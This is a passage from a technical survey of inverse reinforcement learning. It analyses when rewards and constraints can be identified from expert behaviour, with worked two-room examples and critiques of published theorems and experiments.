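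With cycles of lengths 2 and 3, an agent can return to A after any number of steps from 2 upwards, so it can lengthen the shortest path to each state until all the paths end at the same time. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + RR′ is always enough, where R and R′ are the lengths of two such cycles through the starting state and d is the number of steps needed to reach the most distant state. In the example this gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, but listing the paths shows that five steps are enough. Kim and colleagues (2021) published a closely related analysis for deterministic transitions with no final reward. Cao and colleagues extend it to any known final reward, and to random transitions if there are enough independent actions.

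The observer must know that final reward. Suppose our expert also receives 2.20 for being in B when time runs out. It then chooses B 75% of the time at every step, including the last. An observer who assumes there is no final reward will wrongly conclude that the expert earns 1.10 for each choice of B and nothing for being in B.

Behaviour can also contradict the assumption that the reward stays the same. Suppose an expert chooses B with probabilities of 90%, 75% and 50% at its three steps, whichever room it is in. The last two steps imply that being in B is worth 2.20 more than being in A. If that were also true at the first step, the expert would choose B there with probability 75%, not 90%. Either the reward changed, or the observer is wrong about something else, such as γ or the final reward.

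### Rewards that change as little as possible

If the reward can change at every step, one number for each state at each step is left undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two ways of choosing among the many rewards that fit. One is to choose the reward that changes least often, and the other is to choose rewards that need the fewest features, without knowing the features in advance. The paper assumes that λ is 1, that the transition probabilities are known and that there is no reward after the deadline.

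To find the fewest changes, their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain, starts a new stretch before it, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. They prove that no reward that fits the policy has fewer changes, and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The proof relies on the fact that whether a constant reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on what follows it. The published argument for this adjusts only the last reward of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be constant. Adding the same potential shaping to every step of the stretch repairs the argument.

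The theorem guarantees the smallest number of changes, not a unique reward. At least three rewards explain the expert who chooses B with probabilities of 90%, 75% and 50%:

| Explanation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Changes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes B, with a bonus for choosing it at first | 2.20 for being in B, 1.10 for choosing B | 2.20 for being in B | 2.20 for being in B | 1 | 2 |
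| Likes B, but less at the end | 4.39 for being in B | 4.39 for being in B | 2.20 for being in B | 1 | 1 |
| Is paid for choosing B | 2.20 for choosing B | 1.10 for choosing B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Counting changes leaves a tie between the first two explanations, and counting features leaves a tie between the last two. The backward algorithm puts the change after the first step, as in the first explanation, because a constant reward can explain the last two steps. That placement comes from the search order and is not evidence about the expert.

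Finding the fewest features is also computationally hard. It means arranging the rewards in a matrix, with one column per step, and minimising its rank. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it, but minimising the nuclear norm also favours small rewards. After shifting each step's rewards to average 0, which doesn't affect behaviour, the norm is 6.59 for the expert who likes B less at the end and 2.46 for the one who is rewarded for choosing B. Both need only one feature, but minimising the norm would always select the second over the first.

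In their experiments, the true rewards had the assumed structure. They tested the backward algorithm in a grid of 25 cells, with 50 steps and five changes of reward at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes in each of ten trials. It did the same with 8 million recorded trajectories, but found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, the algorithm allowed for more error in the estimated policy, so fewer changes were enough to explain that policy.

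They tested the nuclear-norm method on an agent whose wish to be at home or near water varied over time. They learned the reward in an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour in one grid with barriers and another with cells that were hard to leave. The predictions had log-likelihoods of −1.25 and −1.24, close to the −1.25 and −1.22 from the true reward (closer to 0 is better). In the grid with barriers, two earlier methods scored −1.35 and −1.32, worse than the −1.29 from repeating the old policy. One of those methods was at a disadvantage because it could learn only a reward that stays the same over time. The true reward consisted of two features, so the experiment shows that the method can work when its assumption is correct, but not how inaccurate its forecasts are when it isn't.

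## Adding experts, discount factors or environments

An expert who often moves to B may value the move itself or what comes after it. One expert's action probabilities cannot separate these motives, because in the formula

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(next state)]

a higher v in the next state can make up for a lower reward for getting there. Restricting the form of the reward is one remedy. Another is to observe a second expert who has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

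In the two rooms, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, an expert who receives a reward of 2.20 for each step in B chooses B 75% of the time, and so does an expert who receives 1.10 for each choice of B. If γ is 0.8, the first expert chooses B 85% of the time and the second still chooses it 75% of the time. A higher γ increases the value of being in B at the next step but doesn't change the value of an immediate reward.

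### Subtracting one expert from the other

Number the experts 1 and 2. The formula gives the same reward for both, so subtracting one version from the other eliminates the reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(next state)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(next state)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

There is one such equation for each state-action pair. The observer knows the right-hand side, and the unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂. If two different pairs of functions solve the equations, their differences w₁ and w₂ satisfy

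w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(next state)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(next state)] for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this can hold only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. If one is constant, the other must be too. The observer then knows v₁ up to a constant k, and adding k to v₁ adds (1 − γ₁)k to every reward. This proves their theorem that, in value-distinguishing environments, either no reward fits both experts or the reward is unique up to a constant shift.

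For the two rooms with two discount factors, the condition consists of four equations in four unknowns:

- stay in A: (1 − γ₁)w₁(A) = (1 − γ₂)w₂(A)
- switch in A: w₁(A) − γ₁w₁(B) = w₂(A) − γ₂w₂(B)
- stay in B: (1 − γ₁)w₁(B) = (1 − γ₂)w₂(B)
- switch in B: w₁(B) − γ₁w₁(A) = w₂(B) − γ₂w₂(A)

Let d₁ = w₁(B) − w₁(A), and define d₂ in the same way. Subtracting the two equations for staying gives (1 − γ₁)d₁ = (1 − γ₂)d₂, and subtracting the two equations for A gives γ₁d₁ = γ₂d₂. Adding these gives d₁ = d₂. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, d₁ and d₂ must both be 0, so w₁ and w₂ are constant. Two experts therefore determine all four rewards up to an added constant, even if the reward depends on the action.

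When both experts favour B equally strongly in the two rooms, the solution is simple:

v(B) − v(A) = (log-odds of expert 2 − log-odds of expert 1) / (γ₂ − γ₁).

If the experts choose B with probabilities of 75% and 85.3%, the value difference is (1.76 − 1.10)/0.3 = 2.20. The reward for choosing B rather than A is then 1.10 − 0.5 × 2.20 = 0, so the experts like being in B but get no reward for the choice itself. If both had chosen B 75% of the time, the value difference would be 0 and the reward for choosing B would be 1.10.

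The equations also let the observer check the assumptions. The log-odds of choosing B must differ between the two rooms by the same amount for both experts. If they don't, the experts don't share a reward or another assumption is wrong. But this check can miss errors, such as a wrong discount factor. Suppose the second expert's γ is really 0.8 and the observer assumes 0.9. The equations still have a solution, and the observer wrongly concludes that the experts earn 1.65 for being in B and 0.27 for choosing it. This is a serious weakness when the experts are people, because nobody knows their discount factors exactly.

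Changing the transitions can work even if both experts have the same γ. If the door out of A jams, both actions leave the expert in A, so the log-odds of the actions there directly give the difference between their immediate rewards. An observer who watches an expert in this environment can therefore tell apart the three rewards from the earlier anchor-action example.

### A rank test for several experts

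The definition of value-distinguishing environments is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent rank test. The test takes the shaping lists described earlier, one per state in each environment, and computes their combined rank. A constant reward can be written as a combination of the lists from either environment, so this rank is at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum. If the rank is lower, some non-constant change to the reward counts as shaping in both environments, and neither expert's behaviour can reveal it. A similar test for three experts requires a rank of 3|S| − 1.

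In random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank reached its maximum of 35 for all 100 random seeds. The test also succeeded in a 100-cell grid where random moves interfered with the expert's actions to a different extent in each environment. The reward was recovered up to a constant, and was again when only the discount factor varied.

If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the one described earlier for a state-only reward and a single expert. A second discount factor therefore lets an observer drop the state-only assumption in exactly those environments where that assumption would have given a unique answer. It doesn't make the answer unique in other environments, such as the example where an agent in A must go to B or C and then return. Every policy there visits A at every other step, so for any given γ, extra reward in A adds the same amount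 to every policy's return, and no choice of discount factors can reveal it.

Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider environments with an exogenous variable, a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state. Adding 1 to the reward on every rainy day changes the return of every policy equally, so behaviour cannot show whether the experts like rain. Observing experts in different climates doesn't help, because none of them can choose the weather.

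Their results assume entropy-regularised experts. They say the results extend to any strongly convex regulariser, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's squared-penalty example shows that the results can fail when an expert never takes a particular action.

A second environment may also be hard to find, as in Rawat and Rust's example of the Danish car tax. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts to an environment that changes over time, as in financial markets. This works only if the expert's reward stays the same.

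### Forecasting without knowing the whole reward

The ambiguity about rain does not matter if the observer only wants to predict behaviour in another climate. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. The observer can test this with ranks too, and needs to know only the third environment's transitions and discount factor.

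For example, suppose two experts with different discount factors choose between rooms B and C, always returning to room A. Their behaviour leaves only the comparison of A with B and C undetermined. That comparison doesn't matter for an expert with a third discount factor, but it does if the agent can also stay in A.

Rolland and colleagues also show that two experts with different discount factors are enough to forecast behaviour under any new discount factor if the environment has one action that commutes with every other action. Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the agent the same chance of ending up in each state. An action that leaves the state unchanged always commutes with the others, so the two rooms meet the condition.

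They tested transfer in a grid where wind pushed the agent in a random direction at each step. After they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, more experts did not make the reward any less ambiguous. Some ambiguity remained, but the learned reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

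Another experiment used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of its decisions. The combined rank for two levels of volatility was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, the learned reward predicted the firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover it exactly, including the additive constant. The true reward did have that form, so the result depends on choosing the right features.

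### Transfer to every nearby environment

An observer who doesn't know the new environment in advance needs a stronger guarantee. The theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mentioned earlier gives the exact condition. It covers experts who may face constraints, and assumes a strictly convex regulariser that makes the expert use every action. The rewards that fit the expert in one environment all give the same optimal behaviour under all nearby transition probabilities and all constraint thresholds if and only if each differs from the true reward by a constant.

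A constant shift never changes the best policy, which proves one direction. For the other, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour loosen the thresholds until no constraint affects the expert. Two rewards can then agree under every nearby set of transition probabilities only if their difference is potential shaping under all of them. To rule out all differences except constants, they construct two environments in which the states form a line. In one, the first action leaves the agent where it is and the second moves it one step along the line. In the other, these effects are swapped. Only constant shifts count as shaping in both. From this pair, they construct two environments that have the same property and are as close to the original as required. It follows that a single expert is never enough when there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action.

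The theorem concerns exact agreement, so it doesn't imply that a small change in the environment causes a large error. Compare the true reward of 2.20 for each step in B with the earlier shaped version, which gives 2.20 for entering B and −2.20 for leaving it. If "switch" starts to fail in A, they forecast that the expert will choose it with these probabilities:

| Failure rate of "switch" in A | True reward | Shaped reward |
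|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

The shaped reward acts like the true reward plus a bonus for trying the door. The bonus is γ times the failure rate times the difference in potential between the rooms, or 0.5 × 0.01 × 4.39 = 0.02 in the first row. If the potential difference were 100 times larger, the same 1% failure rate would create a bonus of 2.20 and raise the forecast to 92%. An observer who can bound both the change in the environment and the size of the potential can therefore bound the error in the forecast, even without knowing the reward up to a constant.

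### When environments are nearly alike

Two different discount factors pass the rank test however close they are, but the formula for v(B) − v(A) divides by their difference, so the closer they are, the more it magnifies errors. An error of 0.05 in one expert's log-odds becomes an error of 0.17 in the value difference when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and an error of 5 when they are 0.5 and 0.51.

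An error of less than one percentage point can then reverse the conclusion. If γ₂ is 0.51, the second expert chooses B 75.4% of the time. An observer who records 74.6% concludes that being in B has a value of −2.12 to the experts, who accept this because each choice of B gives them a reward of 2.16. With γ₂ = 0.8, an error of the same size only lowers the estimated value of being in B from 2.20 to 1.99.

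In the space of rewards, the rewards that fit one expert in the two rooms form a plane, and those that fit the other form a second plane. The planes cross along a line that contains the true reward and the rewards that differ from it by a constant. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, they cross at an angle of 12°. With 0.5 and 0.51, the angle is only half a degree, so a reward can be very close to both planes but far from the line.

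Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest, since the smallest is always 0 because of constant shifts. The ratio is about 9.5 for the first pair of discount factors and 250 for the second.

Errors in the transition probabilities cause a further problem, because they can make an environment that fails the rank test appear to pass it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass whenever the second-smallest singular value exceeds

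ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

(The paper uses the term "eigenvalue", but the matrix is generally not square.) In the two rooms, this allows an ε of up to about 0.16 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, but only 0.009 when they are 0.5 and 0.51.

Even after an observer has settled on one reward, errors in estimating it affect the policy for a new environment. Rolland and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour in 2024, studied when learned rewards transfer. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how estimation errors carry over. A simple method estimates the reward from the expert, then treats it as correct when planning for the new environment. Any error in fitting the equations for the expert's environment then affects the new policy's estimated value in direct proportion. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations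 for both environments together, which cancels this direct effect, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 2,500 recorded episodes from the original environment, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the new environment's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy improved only slightly, with its shortfall from the best policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168. Hao and colleagues' analysis starts from one representative reward, chosen by an anchor assumption. If that assumption is wrong, as in the jammed-door example, more accurate estimation doesn't correct it.

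### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn a great deal about the reward, even from a strictly optimal expert. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and a constant shift. The observer therefore cannot determine the scale or the shift, even with unlimited experiments.

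The three-room example shows how experiments can reveal the size of a preference. Suppose earlier choices have shown that B is the best room and A the worst, so we can set their rewards to 1 and 0. The reward in C is 0.9, but the observer doesn't know this. In every room, the observer offers the expert a choice between going to C for certain and a gamble that leads to B with probability p and to A otherwise. The choice doesn't affect later options, so the expert gambles only if p is above 0.9. It chooses C when p is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the gamble when p is 0.9375. After four experiments, the observer knows that the reward in C is between 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further experiment can halve this range.

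Amin and Singh show that when an observer can choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to learn the reward as fully as possible. If only certain environments are available, a greedy method that always picks the most informative one next is nearly optimal. But a constant reward still fits after any series of experiments, so the observer must assume the expert isn't indifferent. Observing several tasks can also narrow down an unknown constraint.

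In a game, one player's strategy is part of the other's environment. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park half the time and the south the other half. One poacher doesn't care about rangers, and another gets a reward of 2 for avoiding them. The two areas are equally risky, so both poachers go to each area half the time, and a record of any length would look the same for both. If the rangers always patrol the north, the first poacher still goes to each area half the time, but the second, with λ = 1, goes south 88% of the time.

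*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* proves that in some games this problem arises whichever single strategy the first player repeats. Even with unlimited data, no method can then guarantee, with probability above one half, that the first player's loss from planning with the learned reward will be below a certain positive amount. The paper instead has the first player vary its strategy, choosing the strategies that are most informative about the other player's reward. In the games it studies, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this makes the loss shrink towards 0 as observations accumulate. For this, the first player needs only a reward that predicts the other player's responses well enough, not the exact reward.

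## Learning a constraint that reproduces the expert: three assumptions

In the two rooms, an expert who always switches earns 2/3, although moving to B and staying there would earn 1. An observer who knows the reward can look for a constraint (c, β) that explains the difference.

Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to search for a constraint that reproduces the expert's behaviour. A program finds a good policy under its current guess at the constraint, revises the guess, and repeats both steps until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that one version of this search finds the expert's policy. Their constraints limit expected cost, as (c, β) does here, and are called soft because a single episode may exceed the limit.

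### Pricing out the policies the expert did not choose

The observer fixes β in advance, which loses nothing in principle because multiplying c and β by the same positive number gives an equivalent constraint. The procedure starts with an empty list of policies and alternates between two operations:

- Policy search: among the policies with J(π, c) ≤ β, find the one with the highest return J(π, r) and add it to the list.
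- Cost adjustment: choose the cost function c that makes the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's cost J(π_E, c) at or below β.

Here π_E is the expert's policy. A listed policy that earns more reward than the expert must break the expert's constraint, or the expert would have used it. The adjustment concentrates on the listed policy with the lowest constraint cost because the new constraint has to exclude every listed policy. *ILCL* (2025) uses a similar alternation to learn rules about the order of events, written as temporal logic formulas.

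In the two rooms, let the true cost be 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else, with β = 0.5, and consider only deterministic policies. The search starts with no costs and finds the policy that switches in A and stays in B. The adjustment then raises this policy's cost as far as it can. If costs must lie between 0 and 1, it assigns a cost of 1 to staying in B, which the expert never does, and 0.375 to switching out of A, which brings the expert's cost to 4/3 × 0.375 = 0.5. The first policy now costs 1.375, so the next search rejects it and finds the expert's policy.

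The procedure has recovered the expert's policy in two rounds, but the constraint it learned assigns a cost to leaving A, which the true constraint doesn't. Without an upper limit on costs, the adjustment would have no solution, because it could always raise the cost of staying in B. Gaurav and colleagues' theorem doesn't state such a limit, but their experiments use a neural network whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

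### The theorem and its proof

Their Theorem 1 concludes that the last policy added to the list generates the same trajectories as the expert's. It assumes that:

- the reward is never negative;
- there are finitely many policies;
- no other policy has the same return as the expert's.

Policies that generate the same trajectories have to count as one for this purpose, such as the two policies that never leave A.

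Gaurav and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the steps are easier to follow forwards. Suppose the procedure has not yet found the expert's policy.

1. The expert's policy satisfies the current constraint in every round, because the adjustment requires it to. (The initial cost function must allow it too, as a cost of 0 everywhere does.) Every listed policy therefore earns at least J(π_E, r), or the search would have preferred the expert's policy.
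2. No other policy has the expert's return, so every listed policy earns strictly more. This is where uniqueness enters.
3. Define a cost function ĉ(s, a) = β r(s, a)/J(π_E, r). The division needs a positive expert return. Because the reward is never negative, ĉ is never negative either.
4. Under ĉ, a policy π costs β J(π, r)/J(π_E, r). The expert's cost is exactly β, so the adjustment may choose ĉ. By line 2, every listed policy costs more than β.
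5. The adjustment chooses a cost function that is at least as good as ĉ by its own criterion. Under the chosen function, too, every listed policy costs more than β.
6. The next search therefore cannot return a policy that is already on the list. Since there are finitely many policies, it must eventually return the expert's. This is where finiteness enters.

If there were infinitely many policies, the list could grow forever. If another policy had the same return as the expert, line 2 would imply only that the listed policies have at least the expert's return. One of them could then have a cost of exactly β under ĉ, so the search might return it again.

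Non-negativity matters less than its place among the assumptions suggests. The algebra still works when some rewards are negative, as long as the expert's return is positive, although ĉ then contains negative costs. Non-negative rewards don't guarantee a positive return, since an expert who never leaves A earns 0, and the formula for ĉ would then divide by zero.

The construction also needs β to be positive. When β is 0, ĉ is 0 everywhere and excludes nothing, so the proof doesn't cover hard constraints written with β = 0. In their gridworld experiments, Gaurav and colleagues avoid this by setting β to 0.99 and the cost of a forbidden cell to 1, so that a single visit made with certainty exceeds the limit.

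The search should stop as soon as it finds the expert's policy, and keep the constraint under which it found that policy. Once the expert's policy is on the list, no adjustment can raise the lowest cost among the listed policies above β. A cost of 0.25 for every state-action pair in the two rooms then counts as a perfect solution, because every policy has a cost of exactly 0.5. But this constraint forbids nothing, and the best policy under it is to move to B and stay there. The theorem still holds for the last policy added, because the policy of moving to B and staying there was already on the list.

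### A constraint that only caps the reward

With the cost function ĉ, a policy satisfies J(π, ĉ) ≤ β exactly when its return is no higher than the expert's. The constraint therefore caps the return but does not identify which rooms or actions are dangerous.

With β = 0.5 and an expert return of 2/3, the cap charges 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for each step in B, whichever action the agent takes there. All three of these constraints make always switching the best allowed deterministic policy:

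| Cost function | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Cost of switching, then staying in B | Cost of always switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by the procedure | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| Reward cap | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

(The procedure leaves the cost of staying in A undetermined, because neither the expert nor the listed policy ever stays there. The table sets it to 0.)

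The constraints give different results when the agent starts in B. Under the true cost, an agent that always switches incurs zero cost and earns 4/3. Under the cap, the first step alone has a cost of 0.75, which is more than β, so no policy is allowed and an observer who had learned the cap would conclude that the task was impossible.

The cap makes an expert's policy the best one allowed whenever its return is positive and no other policy has the same return, whatever the reason for the expert's behaviour. This holds even if the expert always switches because it is clumsy. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. The cap shows that such a constraint always exists under the theorem's assumptions. So finding a constraint that fits is not evidence that the expert obeys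 one, just as finding a reward that fits is not evidence that it has a goal.

The theorem thus promises the expert's policy and not the expert's constraint, which, as Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge, their method may not find.

### Uniqueness fails when policies can be mixed

So far the expert could choose only among deterministic policies. If it may also randomise, its best choice is the policy described earlier that stays in B with probability 3/5, which has a return of 5/6 and a true cost of exactly 0.5.

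Another policy has the same return as the expert's. Before starting, an agent could choose "switch, then stay in B" with probability 5/6 and "always stay" with probability 1/6. This mixture's return is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 = 5/6, but its true cost is also 5/6, above the limit of 0.5. The reward cap now assigns a cost of 0.6 to each step in B, so it gives both the expert's policy and the mixture a cost of 0.5. An agent that obeys the cap may therefore choose the mixture, which matches the expert's return but breaks the expert's constraint.

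When every randomised policy counts, the uniqueness assumption fails in almost every case where there is a constraint to discover, not only in this example. A constraint that makes a difference keeps the expert's return below the maximum. Unless that return is the lowest possible, the line of policies with the same return passes through the inside of the triangle of occupancy measures, so it contains infinitely many points. The same is true of any polytope with at least two dimensions.

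The uniqueness assumption is easy to overlook because a later doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025), restates the theorem without it. The thesis still concludes that the final policy generates the expert's trajectories, but its proof treats "not equivalent to the expert" as if it meant "has a different return". The proof therefore shows only that the final policy has the same return as the expert, and the mixture above also has that return while behaving differently.

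We can repair the proof by assuming instead that the expert's policy is the only best policy under the true constraint, and that the procedure can choose the true cost function. Any other policy that earns at least as much as the expert must then break the true constraint, because otherwise the expert's policy would not be the only best one. Every listed policy therefore has a true cost above β, so the true cost can replace ĉ in lines 3 to 5. Finiteness is still necessary, but the reward may be negative and other policies may have the same return as the expert's.

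The published proof fails in the example with the randomising expert, but the procedure still succeeds, at least with two rooms. The first search finds the policy that moves to B and stays there. With costs limited to the range from 0 to 1, the adjustment then assigns a cost of 1 to staying in B and 0 to switching. The next search returns the expert's policy.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) also relies on the true cost rather than a cap. Its method resembles Gaurav and colleagues', but it sets the threshold in each round to the expert's cost under the current cost function. It chooses cost functions with a "no-regret" rule, so that over many rounds they separate the learned policies from the expert nearly as well as the best single cost function in the class would.

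Choosing the cost functions with a no-regret rule limits the learned policies' true cost. In each round, the learned policy costs no more than the expert under that round's cost function. If the learned policies cost much more than the expert under the true cost function, that function would have separated them from the expert better than the functions the rule chose, and a no-regret rule prevents this. Kim and colleagues conclude that at least one of the learned constraints gives a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. Its excess cost shrinks to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

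This guarantee requires the true cost function to be in the class being searched, but it doesn't require a unique policy or an optimal expert. It is also weaker, because the learner need not behave like the expert. For many uses that is better, because the guarantee would still rule out the mixture in the long run, since the mixture's true cost exceeds the expert's by 1/3, but would allow a different policy that was just as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

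### Finite precision and shifted rewards

Gaurav and colleagues defend the assumption of finitely many policies on practical grounds. A computer stores even continuous policy parameters with finite precision, so the number of possible policies is finite, "albeit possibly very large".

This is correct, but it gives no useful limit on the running time. The policy networks in Gaurav and colleagues' experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between them. At 32 bits each, those weights alone have more than 10^39,000 possible settings. Many settings give the same policy, but a bound of this kind is still of little use for a procedure that they run for at most ten rounds.

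Finite precision can also make the uniqueness assumption true in a way that hardly helps. Suppose the two-room agent can mix policies only with weights that are multiples of 0.01. It can no longer match the return of 5/6 by mixing "switch, then stay in B" with "always stay", but it can give the first policy a weight of 0.84. This mixture earns 0.84 and so costs 0.504 under the cap, just above the limit of 0.5, although its true cost is 0.84. Estimating the mixture's cost under the cap from 50 trajectories, the number in each of Gaurav and colleagues' datasets, would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to detect an excess of 0.004.

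A finer grid makes this worse because it contains mixtures whose returns are even closer to the expert's. The limited precision of computers can be used to argue for finiteness, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the proof, which needs exact costs and exact solutions to both optimisation problems.

Their defence of non-negativity is that an observer can add a constant to every reward without changing how it ranks policies. Even where this holds, as in tasks that never end, the cap changes. Its margin, meaning the amount by which a better policy exceeds β, is

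β [J(π, r) − J(π_E, r)]/J(π_E, r).

A shift leaves the difference in the numerator alone but changes the denominator. In the original example with deterministic policies, the table shows the effect on the policy that moves to B and stays there:

| Shift in every reward | Expert's return | Better policy's return | Cap's charge per step in A | Cap's charge per step in B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
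| −0.3 | 0.067 | 0.4 | −2.25 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| +10 | 20.667 | 21 | 0.242 | 0.266 | 0.008 |

Adding 10 makes the cap almost the same in both rooms, and the better policy then exceeds the limit by less than a thirtieth of the original margin. Subtracting 0.3 increases the margin but makes the cost in A negative.

A small margin weakens the guarantee but not the procedure. The cost adjustment doesn't use the reward, so a harmless shift leaves its list of policies and available cost functions unchanged. In the two rooms, the cost function it selected gave the better policy a margin of 0.875, whatever the shift. But the proof relies on the cap to show that some cost function can exclude every listed policy. If a computer can estimate costs only to within 0.01, the cap for the rewards shifted by 10 is no longer enough to show this.

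The procedure, the theorem and the formula for ĉ are from Gaurav and colleagues' paper. The following are not in the paper but follow from the definitions and the steps of the proof: the two-room calculations, the argument that the cap explains any such expert, the failure under mixed policies, the repair with the true cost, and the effect of shifts on the margin.

### What happened in the experiments

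The theorem's method raises the cost of the lowest-cost listed policy, whereas the method that Gaurav and colleagues tested raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of all the listed policies. This is easier to compute, but they point out that it loses the guarantee of convergence. With β = 0.5, for example, costs of 3 and 0.2 for two listed policies have a higher average than costs of 0.7 for each, but only the second pair excludes both policies. To reduce such problems, the method gives more weight to policies and trajectories that are unlike the expert's. A version that used only the latest policy cycled in one of the gridworlds.

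In two experiments, a simulated robot, called Ant or HalfCheetah, had to keep its position along one axis at −1 or above. Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with two others. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), by Malik and colleagues (2021), learns hard constraints. GAIL-Constraint is a version of an imitation method that trains a network to tell the learner from the expert. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true cost functions. Behavioural mismatch measures how far apart the learner's and expert's visits are. Lower is better for both, and the figures are averages over five runs:

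| Method | Constraint error, Ant | Constraint error, HalfCheetah | Behavioural mismatch, Ant | Behavioural mismatch, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues' method | 0.07 | 0.05 | 6.84 | 10.16 |
| ICRL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 9.50 | 7.50 |
| GAIL-Constraint | 0.17 | 0.20 | 8.02 | 14.38 |

Gaurav and colleagues' method had by far the lowest constraint error on both robots. On HalfCheetah, ICRL matched the expert's behaviour better, even though its constraint error was seven times as large. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 7.49 for Gaurav and colleagues' method and 4.97 for ICRL, so five runs are too few to tell which imitates better. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the result to the policy search, which did not find the best policy under their more accurate constraint.

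The low constraint errors are partly due to the experimental design. The network that learned the cost function received only the robot's position along the relevant axis, so it could not learn a constraint based on speed, actions or other features, including a reward cap if the reward depends on them. The experiments show that the method can find the boundary when it is given the relevant variable, but not that it would choose the right variable itself.

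Constraint error also doesn't reliably indicate whether a constraint reproduces the expert. In the two rooms, the reward cap reproduces the always-switching expert perfectly but has an error of 0.16. A cost of only 0.5 for staying in B has a smaller error, 0.06, yet allows the agent to stay in B forever. Gaurav's thesis notes that the error between equivalent constraints can be arbitrarily large if costs are unbounded, and gives this as a reason to report behavioural mismatch as well.

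On four simpler tasks (two gridworlds and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart), the method had constraint errors of 0.02 to 0.08. It beat both competing methods on both measures in every task, though in one gridworld its behavioural mismatch was only slightly lower than GAIL-Constraint's (1.26 against 1.29). When the agent slipped in a random direction 10% of the time in one gridworld, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, which Gaurav and colleagues attribute to the agent visiting more states. When it slipped 50% of the time, the error was back to 0.08 because the demonstrations had become too noisy.

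In the gridworlds, raising β from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 also made the learned constraints less accurate, with high costs in more places. This can happen because a higher β allows higher costs on things the expert does. In the two rooms, for example, the unnecessary cost on leaving A is 0.75 × β. For the robots and the cart, Gaurav and colleagues chose β by trying two values, but an observer who doesn't know the true constraint cannot choose the value with the lowest constraint error.

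They also applied the method to about 100 recorded trajectories from a German motorway, where nobody knows the true constraint. The learned cost function required a larger gap to the car in front at higher speeds, equivalent to about 3 to 4 seconds of travel, which is a plausible rule for safe driving. Unlike the two rival methods, this one did not penalise very large gaps. But the distances are measured between the cars' centres, so they include part of each car's length, and we cannot tell from the data whether the drivers were obeying such a rule or preferred to keep their distance.

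## Narrowing down the constraint itself

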